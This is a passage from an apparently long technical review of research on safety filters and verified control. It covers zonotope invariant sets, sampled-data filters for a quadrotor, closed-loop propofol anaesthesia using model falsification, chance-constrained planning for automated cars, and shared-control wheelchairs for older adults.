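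That period was still only two seconds, and the calculation checks the limits every 0.05 seconds, so it does not rule out a violation in between. Mitchell and colleagues call the restriction to separate time steps a key shortcoming. The method also needs motion that is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant drift, or close enough to affine for a disturbance to account for the difference. A zonotope is always convex, so it may leave out much of a safe region that has dents or holes. In the two-vehicle example, the safe states surround the unsafe ones, so no single convex set can contain all the safe states without including unsafe ones.

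The size of the zonotope also depends on how the program describes it and what the program maximizes. Zhou, Ahn and Mitchell compared two descriptions in *Comparing Parameterizations and Objective Functions for Maximizing the Volume* (2025). The 2019 description fixes the generators' directions, while the other can adjust them but has only as many generators as variables. With fixed directions, they tried three objectives: the sum of the scale factors, the sum of their logarithms, and the true volume. They proved that the logarithm of the volume is concave in both descriptions, so a solver can maximize it efficiently.

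They tested the options on random stable systems with no inputs, over 30 time steps. The table gives the average volume of the invariant set, with the average computing time in brackets, for four of the eight combinations they tried.

| Variables | Fixed generators | Fixed directions, sum | Fixed directions, logarithms | Fixed directions, volume | Adjustable directions, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
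| 3 | 8 | 6.86 (0.02 s) | 5.32 (0.02 s) | 7.07 (0.08 s) | 6.67 (0.22 s) |
| 6 | 10 | 17.51 (0.04 s) | 15.28 (0.04 s) | 21.71 (0.36 s) | 22.80 (1.05 s) |
| 10 | 14 | 25.88 (0.09 s) | 29.28 (0.09 s) | 41.36 (5.93 s) | 55.73 (5.83 s) |
| 15 | 16 | 17.82 (0.22 s) | 23.17 (0.20 s) | 24.59 (1.19 s) | 106.18 (37.42 s) |

For three variables, eight fixed directions beat three adjustable ones. Adjustable directions did better on larger problems, but their computing time rose steeply because the number of values to choose grows with the square of the number of variables. Zhou and colleagues call these conclusions preliminary. They had little computing power, and the systems with more variables also had fewer spare generators, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. They have not yet tried real problems with dozens or hundreds of variables.

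The volumes also exaggerate the gap. With 15 variables, adjustable directions gave about six times the volume obtained with the sum of scale factors (17.82), the weaker result among the quickest goals. Stretching a 15-dimensional shape by 13% in every direction also multiplies its volume by about six.

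## Applied studies: anaesthesia, automated driving and powered wheelchairs

Most control programs take a sensor reading, choose a command and hold it for a fixed interval before taking another reading. During that interval, the machine keeps moving and the program can't react. Mitchell, Yeh and colleagues (2016) designed a safety filter for such machines in *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems*. Co-authors Forrest Laine and Claire Tomlin were at Berkeley.

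### A safety filter that acts at intervals

The car approaching a wall shows why the interval between checks matters. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, it needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose a controller checks its position every half second and finds it 45 metres away. The car can still stop, so a rule designed for continuous control would let it coast. By the next check it is 35 metres away and a crash is unavoidable. At this speed, the controller has to start braking whenever it checks and finds the car less than 50 metres from the wall. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce the extra margin from 10 metres to 2.

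Mitchell and Kaynama (2015), in *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems*, give an example in which starting early does not help. A point falls at constant speed through a Y-shaped corridor, and the controller can change its sideways speed only every two seconds. The point must move diagonally in the arms of the Y and straight down in the stem. From some positions in the arms, it is bound to leave the corridor because the controller has no chance to change its course as it passes the junction. When the interval is fixed, their algorithm identifies these positions exactly, and it can also allow for an interval that varies. It also showed that an earlier algorithm from Mitchell's group had been too cautious because it unintentionally guarded against timing errors as long as the whole interval.

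The 2016 filter relies on a table computed in advance. Row 7, for example, covers states from which the machine can reach a chosen target region in seven intervals without breaking any limit, whatever the disturbance. For each state, the row also gives the commands that are safe to hold until the next reading. After any of these commands, the machine is certain to be in a state that row 6 covers. Each row leads to the next lower one in the same way, down to row 0, the target region, where a backup controller can take over.

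When a pilot gives a command, the filter searches for a row that covers the current state and lists that command as safe. If it finds several, it picks the one with the most intervals left and passes the command on unchanged. If it finds none, it picks the row whose safe commands are closest to the pilot's command. It then moves the command in a straight line towards the centre of that row's safe set, stopping at the edge.

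The researchers tried this on a six-variable model of a quadrotor, with a human pilot choosing the thrust and the roll angle. The filter acted every 0.1 seconds and its table covered ten intervals, or one second. Checking a command against 18 candidate rows took about 0.03 seconds. In a 20-second run, the filter reduced the roll command between 6 and 12 seconds because the drone risked leaving its permitted range of horizontal positions. At about 16 seconds it let a much larger roll command through. The backup controller never had to take over.

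The guarantee depends on that backup controller. Experiments had shown that the controller could stabilize the drone from the target region, but nobody had proved that it would keep the drone safe indefinitely. The filter also did not account for delayed signals or errors in the measured state. It was overly conservative, partly because it represented safe sets as ellipsoids, which fit poorly inside box-shaped limits. Mitchell and colleagues later used zonotopes on the same drone model.

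These conditions still matter to people who build such filters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that guarantees for continuous control do not automatically hold when control is applied only at intervals. It also calls for up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, and for a fallback when the filter's calculation fails. In his slides, Mitchell also questions whether cutting back a person's command is the right way to share control.

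### Anaesthesia: one safe set for different patients

In closed-loop anaesthesia, a controller measures how deeply unconscious a patient is and adjusts the flow of an anaesthetic, usually propofol. In *Benchmark Problem*, Gan, Dumont and Mitchell wrote that the technology was close to feasible but that much work remained to show it was safe and effective. In a talk, Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2017) called safety guarantees a key element for the American and Canadian regulators. Mahdi Yousefi, Klaske van Heusden and Guy Dumont worked in electrical engineering at UBC, and Mark Ansermino in its anaesthesiology department.

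Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control*, used a model with four state variables, each a concentration of propofol. One is the concentration in the blood plasma, where the drug enters. Two more describe tissues that exchange the drug with the plasma quickly, such as muscle, or slowly, such as fat. The fourth, Cₑ, is the concentration at the "effect site", the brain. The strength of the effect, from 0 for a fully awake patient to 1 for the maximum, is

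E = Cₑ^γ / (EC₅₀^γ + Cₑ^γ),

where EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ sets how steeply the effect rises.

Clinicians see the effect as an index that runs from 100 (awake) down to 0. The researchers wanted to keep it between 40 and 60, which in their simulations meant keeping Cₑ between 1.52 and 2.28 milligrams per litre. They also limited the other concentrations and the infusion rate, which cannot be negative because a pump cannot remove propofol from the body. If the plasma already contains too much, the concentration in the brain keeps rising after the pump stops, so the filter has to act before the index reaches its limit.

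Patients absorb and clear the drug at different rates, so each has a different viable set. The researchers computed the set for each patient model and kept only the states common to all of them. From any state in this overlap, every patient has some safe course of treatment, but a single infusion rate may not suit them all, because one patient might need more drug and another less. Yousefi and his co-authors argue that one rule can work for all the models because the drug enters each of them at the same point, and only the strength of its effect there differs. The infusion rate that pushes the state back into the overlap fastest is then the same for every model.

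They tested the rule on models of 15 patients aged 20 to 29, taken from a published set of 44. An ordinary controller brought each simulated patient into the safe set before they switched on the filter. In the case they examined in detail, the index briefly dropped below 40 without the filter and stayed within the limits with it. The same filter kept all 15 within the limits. These simulations assumed that the filter could measure every concentration, that it knew EC₅₀ and that the drug acted without delay, none of which is true in an operating theatre.

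In *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018), Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues dropped the first assumption and added a limit on blood pressure, which propofol often lowers. They used models fitted to recordings from ten at-risk patients who had needed continuous blood pressure monitoring, and simulated the nine for whom they also had models of the depth of unconsciousness.

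The team first gave the filter each patient's own model, which no clinic could do. When blood pressure was allowed to fall by at most 30% or 40% from its starting value, the controller could not bring every patient to an adequate depth of anaesthesia. It could with a limit of 50%, which the researchers used from then on. They next replaced the individual models with the overlap of all the safe sets. Blood pressure stayed within the limit, but most patients never reached an adequate depth because one unusually sensitive model could restrict the dose for everyone.

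Falsification deals with this by discarding models that do not fit the patient. At each reading, the filter compares the measured fall in blood pressure with the fall each model predicts, and discards any model that is off by more than 17 percentage points. Suppose three models predict falls of 15%, 25% and 45%, and the measured fall is 20%. The filter discards the third model and recomputes the overlap from the other two. Its worst case is now a fall of 25% instead of 45%, which leaves room for more propofol. If a sensor fails, the filter discards no models and stays as conservative as before.

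With falsification, all nine simulated patients reached an index between 40 and 60 while their blood pressure stayed within the 50% limit. The journal version is *Falsified Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control With Application to Closed-Loop Anesthesia* (2020).

The researchers used recordings from real patients, but the controller never gave any of them a drug. In the recordings, the first few minutes of blood pressure data could rule out the outlying models, which is useful evidence for falsification. However, every simulated patient matched a model that the filter already had, and the threshold of 17 points was the largest error the team had found in the same ten patients. If a new patient responded differently from all of them, the filter might discard every model or keep a misleading one. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and list the assumption of a known, finite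 set of models among its limitations.

### Driving: a limit on the probability of a collision

An automated car has a similar problem, since other drivers may turn or go straight on. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about how to plan a path around them. Kai Ren and Maryam Kamgarpour were at EPFL in Lausanne, Colin Chen was with Mitchell at UBC, and Hyeontae Sung and Heejin Ahn were at KAIST in South Korea.

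Their planner receives a forecast as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves with one curve for each thing the other driver might do. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every position has some probability. An adversary could therefore put the other car anywhere, and no plan would be safe. The researchers dropped the worst-case game for this reason and required the probability of a collision over the whole manoeuvre to be at most 5%.

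This limit is a much weaker guarantee than the one in the pursuit game, where an evader that starts outside the unsafe set and steers correctly escapes every pursuer the model allows. Even with perfect forecasts, a car that made 1,000 manoeuvres, each with exactly a 5% risk of collision, would be expected to collide in about 50 of them. The limit also treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. It depends on the forecast probabilities being right, whereas a worst-case guarantee depends only on the range of possible behaviour being right.

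To apply the limit, the planner divides the 5% equally among the time steps and the other vehicles. With eight steps and one other vehicle, each step gets 0.625%. For each thing the other driver might do, the car must then stay about 2.5 standard deviations beyond the predicted position of one side of the other vehicle. This division is conservative, so the true risk is usually below 5%.

Forecasts soon become too vague to plan around. In the team's earlier tests, a vehicle's predicted position four seconds ahead varied by up to 28 metres. The car therefore plans the whole manoeuvre, carries out only the first step, observes the other vehicles and plans again. The car risks committing to a turn and then having no acceptable plan left.

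The team compared three planners. The nominal planner applies the margins just described. The robust planner widens them by treating the forecast as equally uncertain in every direction. The contingency planner prepares several paths, each for some of the other drivers' possible choices, and only the first step must be the same in all of them. It can be less cautious because the car will have more information by the time the paths separate.

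For all three, the researchers proved that if the planner finds a plan at every step, the path the car actually follows meets the 5% limit. This assumes that the Gaussian mixture describes the other vehicles correctly. Only the robust planner is also proven to keep finding plans once it has found a first one, under two more assumptions. The number of possible manoeuvres in the forecast must not increase, and whenever the average predicted position moves, the forecast must become more precise by enough to compensate. For example, in one dimension, if the standard deviation shrinks from 2 metres to 1, a margin of 2.5 standard deviations shrinks from 5 metres to 2.5. The average can then move by up to 2.5 metres and the rest of the old plan will still be acceptable.

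In lane-change simulations, the researchers generated forecasts that met these assumptions, and the robust planner always found a plan. They then used CARLA, a driving simulator, with forecasts from the prediction program Trajectron++. The car had to cross a T-junction with one other vehicle and a star-shaped junction with two, 100 times each.

| Planner | Completed, T-junction | Completed, star junction | Travel time, T-junction | Longest planning time, T-junction |
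|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 93% | 92% | 6.88 s | 3.05 s |
| Robust | 85% | 0% | 8.32 s | 2.89 s |
| Contingency | 97% | 95% | 6.62 s | 14.1 s |

The robust planner had the strongest theorem but performed worst. Forecasts for turning vehicles changed too much from one step to the next, which violated the second assumption, and at the star junction its wide margins left it no way through. Replanning clearly helped, since a planner that made only one plan at the start failed every time. But the car needed a new plan every half second, and at the T-junction the slowest calculation in each run took, on average, about 6 to 28 times that long.

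Ren and colleagues report a collision rate of 0% for completed runs, calculated by drawing 10,000 new samples of the other vehicles from the forecasts that the planner had used. This confirms that the margins are cautious, but it can't reveal errors in the forecasts. The rate also excludes runs in which the planner got stuck, which happened to the nominal planner in 7% of runs at the T-junction. Getting stuck is not the same as crashing, but the 5% limit does not cover what happens afterwards.

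### Wheelchairs: who should be in control

Mitchell's wheelchair research began with CanWheel, a Canadian team project on how people use powered wheelchairs and how to improve them. His UBC Designing for People biography lists him as CanWheel's engineering project lead from 2009 to 2015. From 2018 to 2020 he co-led CoPilot, a project in the Canadian research network AGE-WELL on powered wheelchairs that share control with their users. The wheelchair and filter research were connected from early on, as CanWheel helped fund Mitchell, Chen and Oishi's *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems* (2012).

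A wheelchair that prevents collisions could greatly help older adults with cognitive impairment. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, note that safety concerns may keep such people from being allowed a powered wheelchair. Those in long-term care can lose much of their independence as a result. Researchers had built several intelligent wheelchairs by then, but had tested few of them with this group.

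Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016; journal issue published 2017), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, asked what these users wanted. Mitchell was the last of ten authors, who included Alan Mackworth at UBC and Alex Mihailidis in Toronto. The team used a mock intelligent wheelchair with three modes, each with a different way of sharing control between the user and the chair. Two related 2014 papers in Mitchell's publication list describe the research as a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the intelligent machine.

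The participants wanted to stay involved by operating the chair, making the larger decisions about a journey, or both. They also described situations in which a chair that drove itself would help. A filter that acts only near danger fits the wish to stay involved, since it leaves ordinary driving to the user. It offers less to someone who would sometimes rather choose a destination and let the chair drive.

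Simulation could not have produced these findings. The researchers could run the same junction 100 times in CARLA and let the car fail without hurting anyone, but the simulation included no person with a preference about who steered. The test of the drone filter involved a human pilot, but the results Mitchell presented concern the drone's path and the altered commands, not whether the pilot found the changes acceptable.

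Using a hidden operator, the researchers could ask about chairs that did not yet exist without exposing frail people to unreliable software, but the study cannot show whether a real system would avoid collisions. A person can recognize a doorway or an approaching walker far more reliably than an early wheelchair computer could, so participants may have judged the automatic modes more kindly than they would judge a chair that stopped for no reason. The preferences people state after a trial may also change once they use a chair every day.

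How and colleagues instead evaluated a working system, an attachment for powered wheelchairs that used cameras to prevent collisions and audio prompts to guide the user around obstacles. In 2014 Mitchell, Pouria TalebiFard and Junaed Sattar published a method for assessing the risk of a driving command when the chair's sensors do not cover all of its surroundings.
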